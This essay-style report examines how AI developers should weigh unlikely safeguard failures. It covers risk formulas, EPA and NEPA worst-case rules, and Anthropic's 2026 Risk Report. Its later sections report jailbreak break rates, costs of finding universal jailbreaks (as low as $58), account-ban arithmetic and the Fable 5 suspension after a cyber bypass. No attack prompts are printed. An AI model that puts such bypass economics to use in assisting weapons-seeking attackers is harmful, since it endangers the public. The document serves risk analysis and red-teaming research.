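Auditors use the term "inherent risk" for the risk that exists before controls are taken into account. In the standard textbook formula, the chance that an audit misses a serious error in a company's accounts is the inherent risk of such an error, multiplied by the chance that the company's controls miss it and the chance that the auditor misses it too. Risk managers use the term more broadly, and some doubt that it refers to anything.

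They object that no organization operates without controls. To estimate a bank's inherent risk of theft, an assessor would have to guess how it would fare without locks, passwords, or checks on the people it hires, but such a bank would fail before it had a level of risk to assess. Almost every risk looks alarming without controls, so the ratings tend to be uniformly high and give little help in choosing between risks.

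Defenders reply that residual risk can hide how much depends on a single control. If thefts are rare because of one alarm system, a manager who looks only at the number of thefts may decide the alarm is a waste of money. To notice that dependence, the assessor only has to specify which controls are switched off and can leave the rest in place.

The reply works well for measuring an AI model's ability, because a developer can build a helpful-only model and test it, which nobody can do with a bank that has no locks. Clymer and colleagues also define their unguarded model narrowly, as one trained to answer every request, so the comparison leaves police and laboratory security in place.

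The objection is stronger against an estimate of the risk from an unguarded model. The table's figure of 380 added deaths assumes that the same 100 people would make an attempt even if a company openly offered a model with no safeguards, and nobody knows whether that is true. If the company would never offer such a model, the figure describes a release that won't happen, but the risk is still worth estimating, even roughly, when thieves could take the weights or the company plans to publish them. A developer can test what an unguarded model can do without claiming to know how many people would misuse it.

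### How Anthropic argued in August 2026

In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum reported that some developers and outside researchers were exploring documents modeled on safety cases, and ways to turn tests of safeguards into estimates of residual risk. Anthropic had published an early example that May, a report on a new set of safeguards. It covered, in order, the threat model, the safeguards, the results of red teaming, and whether the safeguards were sufficient overall.

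The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report uses both kinds of argument. For known weapons, Anthropic acts as though its models have crossed the CB-1 threshold and relies on safeguards. For new ones, it argues from inability, saying that the models can't replace the scarce experts a weapons program would need. Anthropic rated both risks as low, with substantial uncertainty about new weapons, according to a news report carried by the brokerage Webull.

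Anthropic treats known and new weapons differently because it expects AI to help different groups with each. Well-resourced groups can already make known weapons, so it expects AI to matter mainly to less capable attackers in those cases. With new weapons, even a well-resourced group might gain. Mowshowitz mostly rejects this distinction because making a known weapon much easier to produce still matters, even if some groups could already produce it.

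Anthropic roughly estimated the danger from new weapons. According to Mowshowitz, it gave each capable actor a 1–10% chance of making a serious attempt, each attempt a 1–10% chance of producing something much worse than Covid-19, and each finished weapon a 5–20% chance per decade of being used or escaping. Anthropic treated a 1-in-50 chance of catastrophe per decade as the high end, with other estimates as low as 1 in 20,000. For ten such actors, multiplying the high ends of the three ranges gives 1 in 50, and multiplying the low ends gives 1 in 20,000.

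Mowshowitz considers several of the inputs too low, especially the chance of an accidental release, and asks how many actors there are. He also points out that the chance of success should depend on how much AI helps. The uplift model of Clymer and colleagues accounts for this by comparing the chance of success with and without the AI. Anthropic's calculation doesn't, so its three numbers describe how dangerous the world is but can't be used to work out how much the model adds to that danger or how much the safeguards reduce it.

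The argument from inability also depends on how the threshold is worded. Anthropic's old threshold for new weapons covered AI that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers, while the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The Next Web reported that Anthropic says its models may give these attackers significant uplift but don't meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, it would have been much harder to argue that the models lacked the relevant ability.

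Anthropic made the same kind of argument for Mythos 5.1 in September. MCNAIR independently reviewed the public evidence and found that most of it depended on the model's failure to show strategic judgment, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance in red-teaming exercises. Those assessments require many skilled people. The newest automated test for this threshold that the reviewers knew of was from May.

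For known weapons, Anthropic focuses on universal jailbreaks, partly because it thinks sustained help from a model is more dangerous than a single answer. The example safety case assumes the same kind of attacker. Mowshowitz agrees that sustained help is probably worse, but thinks one answer could matter a lot to somebody stuck on one problem. If that is right, a developer could truthfully report that it knows of no universal jailbreak and still have missed a serious danger.

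The Risk Report also describes a failure that no jailbreak test would have caught. The example safety case separately claims that the safeguards will stay in place. Clymer and colleagues defend this claim only briefly, citing the developer's procedures and the view that no outsider is likely to be able to remove the safeguards. At Anthropic, a setting meant for internal use left contractors outside the classifiers' coverage for eleven months. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access to the models in this way, through outside vendors whose screening often could not have stopped even a CB-1 attacker. The setting also turned off logging, so no one reviewed any of the flagged traffic.

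Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the contractors' messages for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and all but 62 of them came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red teaming. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found a few possibly dual-use conversations but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap led to real harm, partly because most of the conversations were short.

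The discovery nevertheless led Anthropic to raise its risk rating from very low in February to low in August. The February report had not considered the contractor platforms. Anthropic changed the rating because the safeguards covered less of the models' use than that report assumed, not because the models were more capable. It now thinks it more likely that there are similar gaps it doesn't know about. Mowshowitz considers this the right thing to worry about. If someone told him they had beaten the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had gone around them instead of finding a jailbreak.

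## Whether an unlikely failure should shape the plan

Bowen and colleagues would test a model without its safeguards even if attackers were "extremely unlikely" to get past them, but they don't say how unlikely a failure would have to be before a company could stop preparing for it.

How far an unlikely failure should change a developer's plans depends on how likely it is, but also on how burdensome each precaution is and how much harm it would avert. People wouldn't tear down their house to prevent a fire, but they buy a smoke alarm even when they don't expect a fire, because the alarm is cheap and a fire could kill the whole family.

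### When a precaution pays

Let p be the chance that a model's safeguards will fail while the model is available, and H the average harm that would follow. A precaution costs C and would avert a share r of the harm. It is worth taking if

p × r × H > C

or, put another way, if p is greater than C / (r × H).

H is an average over all failures, including the many that would do no harm. If nine in ten did no harm and the tenth caused a $100 billion disaster, H would be $10 billion. C includes both the company's own spending and what other people lose, such as research that scientists could have done with the model. The formula counts harm to strangers in full, so a company that cared only about its own losses would take fewer precautions than the formula implies.

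In an invented example, H is $10 billion. The developer can spend $5 million preparing for a failure, for example by keeping a team ready to shut off a jailbreak and agreeing on a response with health authorities. Suppose this averts 20% of the harm, or $2 billion. Withholding the model instead would avert all of the harm but cost $500 million in lost revenue and lost benefits to users.

| Precaution | Cost | Harm averted if safeguards fail | Pays if the chance of failure is above |
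|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare for a failure | $5 million | $2 billion | 0.25% |
| Withhold the model | $500 million | $10 billion | 5% |
| Withhold the model when other models would supply four fifths of the harm anyway | $500 million | $2 billion | 25% |

If the chance of failure is 1%, preparing averts an expected $20 million of harm for $5 million. Withholding the model averts an expected $100 million but costs $500 million, so it isn't worth it. A developer that would prepare anyway should count only the remaining 80% of the harm as averted by withholding, which raises the chance of failure needed to justify withholding from 5% to about 6.2%.

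A test is useful only if its result can change what the developer does. Suppose the developer thinks there is a one in ten chance that the model could help cause harm on this scale, and that otherwise it is harmless. Without a test, preparing would be worth the cost only if the chance of failure were above 2.5%, because nine times out of ten the developer would spend the $5 million on a harmless model. If an accurate test costs $500,000 and the developer prepares only after a bad result, it spends $1 million on average and the threshold falls to 0.5%. Even if the test missed half of the dangerous models, the threshold would fall to 0.75%.

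In this example, a developer that puts the chance of failure at 1% should test the model, prepare if the result is bad, and release it. An executive may be right that failure is too unlikely to justify withholding the model, but that doesn't justify skipping the test.

A failure can still be too unlikely to plan for. In this example, even the test isn't worth its cost if the chance of failure is one in 10,000. But the thresholds fall as the harm, H, grows. If H were $1 trillion, preparing would be worth its cost at one chance in 40,000, and withholding the model at one in 2,000. With a large enough H, the formula can justify almost any precaution, so the decision depends heavily on who estimates H and how.

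### Why it is risky to wait for a first failure

Every user of a hosted model faces much the same safeguards, so a jailbreak that works for one person may work for everyone. Compare two cases in which 1,000 people try to misuse a model over a year. In the first, each person has an independent 0.1% chance of getting past the safeguards. In the second, there is a 0.1% chance that somebody finds a universal jailbreak and shares it with all the others. On average, one person gets past the safeguards in either case.

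If each person's chance of success is independent, there is a 63% probability that at least one person succeeds during the year, so the developer may soon learn that its safeguards can fail. If everyone depends on the same jailbreak, there is a 99.9% probability that nobody succeeds, so a year without a success is almost no evidence of safety.

Sharing probably strengthens the argument for preparing, because the damage probably grows faster than the number of people involved. Investigators who could stop one person planning an attack may be unable to follow several hundred at once. If every successful misuse did the same damage, the expected loss would be equal in the two cases, and sharing alone would not strengthen the argument.

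A developer that plans to learn from its first failure is also assuming that the failure will be small. If a jailbreak helps people write more convincing spam, the developer can use the complaints to fix the classifier. But it can't recall stolen weights, and nobody can bring back people who died in an attack.

Preparing early is also worth more when a late start would avert much less harm. Vaccines, better screening of DNA orders and repairs to vulnerable software can take months or longer. In the example, the $5 million plan averts 20% of the harm if the developer starts early. If starting after the failure would still avert 18%, the developer should wait unless the chance of failure is above about 2.4%. If a late start would avert only 2%, the developer should prepare early when the chance of failure is above about 0.28%. The argument for acting now is much stronger for a vaccine than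 for a classifier update that engineers can write in an afternoon.

### The case against worst-case thinking

In *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2010) objects to imagining the worst possible outcome and then acting as if it were certain. His own nightmare scenario was that "people keep talking about their nightmare scenarios", as panelists did at a conference he describes when a moderator asked for theirs. They gave the expected answers, such as attacks on the power grid and the financial system.

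A well-known example is the "1% doctrine", discussed in Evans's *Nightmare Scenario* (2012). Under this doctrine, attributed to former US vice president Dick Cheney, a government should respond to a 1% chance of some threats as if it were a certainty. In the example above, a developer that followed it would be willing to spend up to $10 billion to avoid an expected loss of $100 million.

Schneier objects that worst-case thinking focuses on what could go wrong and leaves out the benefits of going ahead. He also objects that it requires anyone who proposes something to prove that disaster is impossible, which nobody can do. Even a year of red-teaming that found no jailbreak would not meet that standard.

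His third objection is that people can use worst cases to support any position or its opposite. A nuclear plant could melt down, but without it a country could run short of power and fall into chaos. Similarly, a new AI model might help someone make a pathogen, but withholding it might keep a laboratory from making a vaccine in time.

Finally, Schneier argues that worst-case thinking rewards ignorance, because the less people know about a danger, the more freely they can imagine it, and they then treat the absence of evidence as a reason to act. He also warns that people who feel they can't wait for proof may act hastily and dangerously. An AI developer that assumed the worst about every untested ability would have to put the tightest restrictions on the abilities it knew least about.

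In *Probability Neglect*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) gives a psychological reason to distrust these judgments. People tend to focus on how bad an outcome would be and give too little weight to its probability. Strong emotions make this tendency worse, but it also occurs without them. In one study he reviews, the average amount people offered for insurance was the same whether the risk was one in 100,000, one in a million or one in 10 million. In another, people would pay only 20% more to reduce a risk of serious injury by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000, although the first reduction is three times as large.

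In *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011) report two experiments they ran. In one, people who had read a vivid description of cancer caused by arsenic in drinking water would pay no more to remove a risk than to remove one a tenth as large. In the other, people wanted the same payment to accept a 1% chance of a painful electric shock as to accept a certain one.

If AI companies' staff and regulators reason this way, a report that a model could help kill a million people will alarm them about equally whether the chance is one in 1,000 or one in a million, even though the expected harm is 1,000 times greater in the first case. Reassurance may not help. Sunstein cites studies in which discussing a small risk made people more worried, even when most of the discussion was trustworthy assurances that the risk was tiny.

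People can misjudge the precaution as well as the danger. In *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010) argue that people frightened by a risk often exaggerate how much a preventive measure would help, which makes r too high. In another paper, they add that decision-makers are especially likely to overreact if they can get credit for responding. A company gets that credit as soon as it announces a dramatic safeguard, even if the safeguard does little.

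Many of these experiments asked members of the public about imaginary payments, so they may overstate the problem among specialists. Sunstein expects experts to pay closer attention to probability and thinks markets may correct some of the errors. But specialists in AI misuse rarely see a confirmed catastrophe they can check their estimates against, so they have fewer chances than insurers to correct themselves.

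One objection is that the numbers are made up, and that multiplying such guesses together can make a prejudice look like a calculation. There is no long record of AI-assisted disasters from which to estimate p. An executive who wants to release a model can put p at 0.2%, which is too low to justify even the $5 million plan, while a colleague who wants to delay it can put p at 6%, and neither can show that the other is wrong. Anthropic's high estimate of the danger from new biological weapons was 400 times its low estimate.

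Almost any useful tool looks intolerable at its worst. A driver can steer a truck into a crowd, and a chemistry library contains information that a poisoner could use. People accept trucks and libraries because they consider how often such harms happen and what life would be like without the tool. If testers strip a model of every safeguard and ask for its most dangerous answers, they will nearly always get something frightening, provided the model has enough scientific knowledge. That result alone doesn't show whether society should keep the model locked up or accept it as it accepts libraries.

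### Worst cases at chemical plants

The United States requires some companies to describe their worst-case accidents. The Environmental Protection Agency's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (1996) covers sites that hold more than a set quantity of certain toxic or flammable substances. The operator has to work out what would happen if the vessel or pipe holding the most of a substance broke.

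For toxic substances, the operator assumes that a gas escapes over ten minutes, or that a liquid spills at once and evaporates from a pool one centimeter deep. It also assumes light wind and stable air, which let a toxic cloud travel far before it thins out. It then calculates the distance at which nearly everyone could breathe the air for an hour without serious or lasting harm. The operator draws a circle with that radius around the site and reports how many people live inside it.

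The operator can count a physical protection in this scenario only if it is passive, meaning it works without people, machinery or power. It must also survive whatever broke the tank. A containment wall qualifies, but automatic shutoff valves, scrubbers and water curtains don't. Some commenters wanted EPA to count active systems that had backups. The agency refused, pointing out that explosions had destroyed pipes that supplied water for firefighting.

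EPA made one exception for a protection that depends on people. If a site has a written procedure that limits how much it keeps in a tank, the operator can base the worst case on that limit. A site that exceeds its limit without updating the analysis violates the rule.

EPA's first proposal, in 1993, would have required operators to assume that everything in a process escaped instantly and that every protection failed. Hundreds of commenters replied that this scenario was technically impossible for complex plants and would not give the public useful information. EPA then narrowed the scenario to the largest vessel or pipe and let operators assume that passive protections would work.

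Most sites must also describe at least one less extreme accident, in which they may take active protections into account. EPA had planned to call these accidents "more likely", but dropped the phrase because catastrophic releases are rare. EPA wanted the worst case to prompt plants and their neighbors to discuss prevention, not to be the main basis for local emergency plans.

A process qualifies for minimal requirements if its worst case would not reach any member of the public and no accident has caused harm off the site in the past five years. Other sites need a fuller program to prevent accidents and respond to them, but they don't have to close just because their worst case would reach a large area. The rule uses the worst case to determine who needs to prepare, much as the expected-loss argument would.

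Applied to AI, EPA's principle would count a safeguard in the worst case only if it would survive the failure in question. If a thief takes a model's weights, the developer could not count classifiers, account bans or trained refusals, just as a plant could not count water pipes that an explosion would break. Filtering the training data is closer to a containment wall because it is more likely to survive the theft. If someone instead jailbreaks the hosted service, the developer could still count account monitoring, provided the jailbreak left it working.

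The comparison with a chlorine tank has limits. A tank can't release more chlorine than it holds, and an operator can look up how the gas will spread, but nobody has a comparable figure for the most dangerous help a model could give. Misuse also involves an attacker who looks for the weakest safeguard, which an accidental leak does not.

The chemical rule also illustrates what critics of worst-case thinking fear, because it requires a distance and a population but no probability. In comments submitted in 2026, the environmental law organization Earthjustice and other groups wrote that over 177 million Americans, nearly half the population, live in a worst-case zone for at least one industrial chemical. That figure doesn't show how many of them will ever breathe a dangerous concentration. The groups used it to oppose EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposal to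 change safety requirements added in 2024. In August, the law firm Spencer Fane expected a final rule later in the year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026).

### The environmental rule that the government dropped

A second American attempt went worse. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. Under regulations from 1978, an agency missing important information had to get it if the cost was reasonable. If the agency couldn't do that and wanted to go ahead anyway, it had to include a "worst case analysis" and indicate how probable the worst case was.

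The rule therefore took probability into account. But it applied where agencies knew least, and it gave them no method for deciding what the worst case was. In 1983 the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body that wrote the regulations, suggested applying the rule only above a minimum probability. Some commenters feared that this would weaken the study of unlikely disasters, and the council withdrew the idea.

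When the Council on Environmental Quality (1986) dropped its requirement for worst-case analysis, it said it still agreed with the rule's aims but thought such analysis was an ineffective way to achieve them and could "breed endless hypothesis and speculation". Commenters had complained that anyone could make a worst case worse by adding another misfortune. Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies risk, told the council that "no one knows how to do a worst case analysis". Lawsuits over the analyses had also made agencies spend time on studies that their own decision-makers didn't find useful.

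The replacement kept part of the old duty. An agency had to disclose what it didn't know, explain why the gap mattered, summarize the credible scientific evidence and evaluate the likely effects using generally accepted methods. It also had to evaluate catastrophic effects that were unlikely, if credible evidence supported the analysis and it was not based on "pure conjecture".

A dispute over a proposed ski resort in Washington State kept the old requirement in the courts for three more years. The Forest Service was unsure how much the resort and the development around it would harm a herd of mule deer. An appeals court held that the service therefore had to prepare a worst-case analysis, even though the council had replaced the rule. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that part of the decision. It held that the Act itself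 had never required worst-case analysis and that the council had good reasons for the change.

The U.S. Supreme Court also noted that the new regulation still required agencies to describe remote but potentially severe effects. It explained that the Act allows unwise decisions as long as they are informed. After a proper study, the Forest Service could have approved the resort even if it expected to lose the whole herd. A developer can likewise report what its model could do without safeguards and still decide to release it.

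The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) removed all of the council's rules for environmental reviews, including the 1986 replacement. The objections from 1986 are still the most useful part of the episode for AI, because anyone writing a threat scenario for a model can also add one more misfortune, such as a more patient attacker, a better laboratory or slower police.

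The EPA mostly avoided that problem by fixing the scenario in advance. Operators know which vessel to assume breaks, how fast it empties, and which protections to count. An AI developer could similarly specify which safeguards are off, what tasks the model must perform, and how much time and money the attacker has. Two teams could then run the same scenario and compare results, even though it might not be the true worst case.

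### Answering the objections

The expected-loss argument counts the costs of caution, so Schneier's complaint about ignoring half of the decision doesn't apply to it. In the worked example, a 1% chance of a $10 billion loss justifies a $5 million plan but not withholding the model. The developer can release the model without proving that failure is impossible if it has good evidence that the chance of this loss is below 5%. It should still prepare for a failure if the chance is above 0.25%.

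His point that worst cases can support either side is a good reason to include worst cases on both sides. Suppose there is a 1% chance that withholding the model would stop researchers from averting $10 billion of harm in a pandemic. That adds $100 million to the expected cost of withholding and raises the threshold from 5% to 6%. The two worst cases no longer cancel each other out, because people can debate the size and probability of each.

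Testing a model without its safeguards also reduces how much planners have to imagine. The environmental regulations told agencies to obtain missing information where they reasonably could, and to imagine a worst case only where they couldn't. A developer can obtain some of the missing information by giving a helpful-only model a hundred virology problems and counting how many it solves. Somebody still has to imagine how many people would use those answers and how much damage they would do, and Schneier's warning applies fully to that part of the work.

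Worst-case planning can make sense even for a tool that is rarely misused. Few truck drivers ever attack anyone, but cities still put barriers around crowded squares and train ambulance crews. They do this without banning trucks. Whether a model deserves tighter control than a truck depends on how much more harm it could do and how well the rest of society could limit that harm.

Probability neglect can make people do too little about a risk as well as too much. In experiments Sunstein describes, people treated a risk below a certain level as if it were zero, but paid far more than the expected loss to insure against a risk above that level. One person may be sensible to ignore a one-in-500,000 risk, but across 200 million people the same risk means about 400 victims, and Sunstein thinks a regulator should take it seriously. A developer whose model has hundreds of millions of users is more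 like the regulator than the individual.

In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, Sunstein suggests that vivid examples can also get people to protect themselves against dangers they would otherwise neglect. That may work for a household that has put off buying flood insurance, but it is risky advice for a company that has to defend its safety budget, because vivid examples can draw attention to remote dangers as well as real ones. In *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2003), he argues that terrorists exploit this effect to produce fear that may greatly exceed the danger. Publishing a worst case without giving a probability could help them do this.

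Planning is harder when nobody can estimate the probability of a failure. Sunstein allows that people might then do well to follow the maximin principle, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. But maximin compares only worst outcomes, so a developer following it strictly would give up a certain cure for a common disease to avoid a barely conceivable catastrophe. Maximin also gives no clear answer when withholding the model could end as badly as releasing it.

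A developer can usually give at least a range for the chance of failure, and may not need anything more exact. In the worked example, someone who puts the chance at 0.5% and someone who puts it at 4% should both prepare for failure and reject withholding the model, so their disagreement need not delay the decision. This is the best reply to the objection that the numbers are made up, and it works well for cheap precautions because their thresholds are so low.

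The formula works less well for expensive precautions, such as withholding a model. Suppose half of a company's experts put the chance of failure at 20%, the other half put it at 0.01%, and the company weights the two estimates equally. The average is about 10%, so the formula favors withholding the model even though half of the experts consider failure almost impossible. The lower estimate hardly affects the average, which would still be about 10% if that estimate were one in 10 million.

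This method gives the most influence to whoever makes the most alarming estimate, which partly restores Schneier's objection. One way to limit that influence is to require credible evidence for a catastrophic possibility before considering it, as the 1986 environmental rule did. A developer could require evidence for any estimated chance of failure, whether 20% or 0.01%, starting with how often attackers have beaten similar safeguards.

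## How often safeguards fail

People regularly get past AI safeguards, both in tests and in public products. The value of p, the chance of failure in the expected-loss formula, depends on what counts as a failure, which can be anything from one paragraph that a classifier should have blocked to months of expert help with a weapon. Counting every bypass puts p close to 100% for most models and makes the average harm, H, tiny, while counting only disasters makes p small and H enormous. A developer can plan sensibly with either pair, but one who combines the high p with the enormous H will conclude that nobody should ever release a model, and one who combines the small p with the tiny H will see no reason to prepare.

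Minor safeguard failures happen often enough for researchers to count them. Serious failures are much harder to study, and the dispute over worst-case planning is mostly about those.

### Break rates in controlled tests

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful capabilities, publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which has scores for 54 models on chemical misuse and 54 on biological misuse. Its attacks range from a single message to a whole conversation. The company collects attacks through public contests and keeps its test questions private so that they don't end up in training data. A break occurs when an attack seeking help with a weapon gets past a model's safeguards, and the published rate is the chance of a break within one attempt.

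The first two columns of figures below are Gray Swan's rates for three models from November 2026. The last two give the chance of at least one break in 50 attempts if every attempt were independent, which is 1 − (1 − b)^50 for a break rate of b.

| Model | Chemical, one attempt | Biological, one attempt | Chemical, 50 attempts | Biological, 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 51% | 77% |
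| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 69% | 81% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 95% | 96% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against chemical misuse fail in only 1.4% of attempts, but someone who made 50 independent attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. With Gemini 4 Neon, they would have the same chance after 12 attempts.

In July 2026, researchers at the networking and security company Cisco got information about biological weapons out of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation, with success rates as high as 88%, according to *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026).

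The extra turns can't explain the whole gap. Five independent attempts at Gemini 4 Neon's biological rate would produce at least one break 27% of the time. To reach 88% in five turns, each turn would need a success rate of about 35%. Some of the gap probably comes from differences between the models, since Cisco's results came out four months before the three in the table. The 88% is also a maximum, not an average. And "information about biological weapons" can range from textbook facts to instructions a weapon-maker could follow, so Cisco may have counted answers a stricter grader would have dismissed.

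The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, gave 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, about the easiest test it could. The testers used no jailbreaks and asked each question only once, so a model that refused was not asked again. They did vary the stated purpose, with some prompts declaring an intention to cause harm, some giving no purpose and some claiming to come from a researcher. The testers call all their figures lower bounds, because ordinary users start pushing back within minutes of a refusal.

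These rates can also change after release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) uses 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some harmless, to track models from ten developers. SecureBio had already found that a model can respond differently to identical prompts on different days. Between October 6 and November 5, 2026, most models' scores stayed flat, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to about 57%. Although this change involved harmless prompts, developers shouldn't rely on a launch-day measurement of how a model handles dangerous prompts if scores can move that far in a month.

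### Why 50 attempts are not 50 coin tosses

The calculation for 50 attempts assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. This matters because two different models could both score 1.4% on a benchmark. On one, every attack has a 1.4% chance of working each time someone tries it. On the other, 1.4% of attacks always work and the rest never do.

Someone who repeats one randomly chosen attack 50 times has a 51% chance of breaking the first model but still only a 1.4% chance of breaking the second. However, an attacker who learns which attacks work on the second model can break it every time. A low average failure rate is therefore less reassuring if the successful attacks are reliable and people share them.

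Gray Swan's November contest suggests that success at breaking safeguards varies widely between people. Over 12 days, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and achieved 157,308 breaks, or 2.8% per message. Only 1,179 people, about one in four, achieved any breaks. If everyone had sent the average of about 1,260 messages, with an independent 2.8% chance of success each time, practically all of them would have achieved at least one.

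Many of the others may have given up early, since a person who sends ten messages at that rate has a three in four chance of never succeeding. But the people who succeeded averaged 133 breaks each. Some were probably more skilled or more persistent, and some had probably found an approach they could reuse. Break rates also varied by model, from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A developer worried about a catastrophe should care less about the average contestant than about what the best few dozen could do with a month and strong motivation.

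Account bans push the other way. Let k be the chance that a failed attempt gets the attacker's account banned. The chance of a break before the ban is then

b / (b + (1 − b)k)

At b = 1.4%, if 1% of failed attempts lead to a ban, an attacker has a 59% chance of getting a break from one account. If 10% lead to a ban, the chance falls to 12%, and the attacker needs about five accounts for an even chance. If 50% do, the chance from one account is under 3%. These ban rates (k) are invented, and the real ones depend on how closely a company watches its users and how hard it is to open a new account. The formula shows that a company can make a model much safer by banning users after a larger share of failed attempts, even if the break rate stays the same.

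Even when an attack works, one answer is rarely enough to build a weapon. An attacker who needs answers to 50 different questions, and has an independent 1.4% chance of success with each attempt, would need about 3,600 attempts. A company that reviews its traffic ought to notice that many. The attacker would need far fewer attempts if one jailbreak worked on most of the questions.

An attacker who gets past every safeguard may still get poor answers. Anthropic's biology trials for Mythos 5.2 gave specialists 16 hours to work on a problem with the model's help. In the results that Mowshowitz quotes, 27 of 32 participants said they couldn't have finished in that time without it, but no report in these trials has so far scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model overrated small variations on existing work and was bad at judging which technical details mattered. Such an attacker could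 therefore save weeks of reading and still end up with a plan that wouldn't work. But a real attacker could also spend months on the problem and test ideas in a laboratory, so 16-hour trials may understate what people could do with the model.

### What a reusable jailbreak costs

A universal jailbreak lets an attacker get many harmful answers much more easily, so the effort needed to find one indicates serious risk better than the success rate of individual attempts. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand automated prompts against four models. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks, and estimated how much an attacker with the same toolkit would spend to find one.

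It took $58 to find an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain FAR.AI tested, and $24 to find one for cyberattacks alone. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it took less than $300. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's attacks. FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak for either model by the same method would probably cost more than $14,000, if one exists.

The difference between $58 and $14,000 is large enough to matter even if both estimates are rough. But $14,000 is not a lot of money for someone planning a mass killing. The example safety case by Clymer and colleagues assumed a novice with up to $30,000, enough to keep searching well past FAR.AI's estimate. A group could also split the cost of a jailbreak, which at $14,000 would be $14 each for 1,000 people.

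FAR.AI's prices assume a low-effort attacker, and for some models a skilled attacker could find roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The prices also exclude the work of building the toolkit, which FAR.AI had already done, so an ordinary criminal starting from nothing might have to spend more. FAR.AI used a sample of known attack types and deliberately held some back, so it describes its result for the two stronger models as a floor and doesn't certify either as secure.

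An attacker who wants help with a weapon doesn't have to use the best-protected model. If Grok 4.5 could give the same help as Fable 5, most attackers would choose the $58 search on Grok. Fable's safeguards matter most where only Fable and a few similar models can help, and a break rate doesn't measure whether other models could give the same help.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 a jailbreak took one of the world's most capable models off the market for 19 days. The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so most of the evidence about how serious the problem was comes from the company that makes the model.

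On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted partners doing defensive cybersecurity work. In the month before, it had moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on the cyber safeguards. It considered them the strongest it had ever put on a model.

Researchers at Amazon nevertheless found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. The model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. After learning of Amazon's report, the US government applied export controls on June 12, three days after the release, that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

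The government cited national security. Anthropic called the suspension a misunderstanding at the time, according to ICT Business' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models*. On June 26, officials let Mythos 5 return to some US organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

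While Fable 5 was offline, Anthropic tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done for Amazon. It found that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. All eight comparison models it listed, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had given Amazon's researchers routine defensive help and none of the abilities that made Fable 5 unusually dangerous.

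If that is right, Amazon's technique bypassed the safeguards only within their safety margin, the probably harmless requests that Fable 5's classifiers block as a precaution. A tracker that counts every bypass would still record it as a break.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks this technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. In the remaining cases, Anthropic expects any information that gets through to be too vague to help an attacker. The 99% figure covers one known weakness and can't be used to estimate how often the next technique will work, because Anthropic trained the classifier on the behavior it was trying to stop. When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, but by Anthropic's account the fix can't have taken much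 capability away from attackers.

The government's reaction is easier to understand given what officials knew on June 12. Somebody had bypassed the company's best safeguards within three days. Even if the bypass was minor, finding one so quickly was some evidence that worse ones might exist, and there was no agreed scale for measuring its severity. Officials knew much more by the end of the month. Anthropic says that researchers at the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

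Anthropic also reported on June 30 that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. But the public had had access to the model for only about three days, so most people who might have found one had little time to try. FAR.AI's failure to find one by late July is better evidence, because it is an outside group that was trying to break the model and did break two competing models.

### Grading a jailbreak by what it adds

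After Fable 5's return, Anthropic published a draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks, which it had been working on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The levels run from 0 (information only) to 4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

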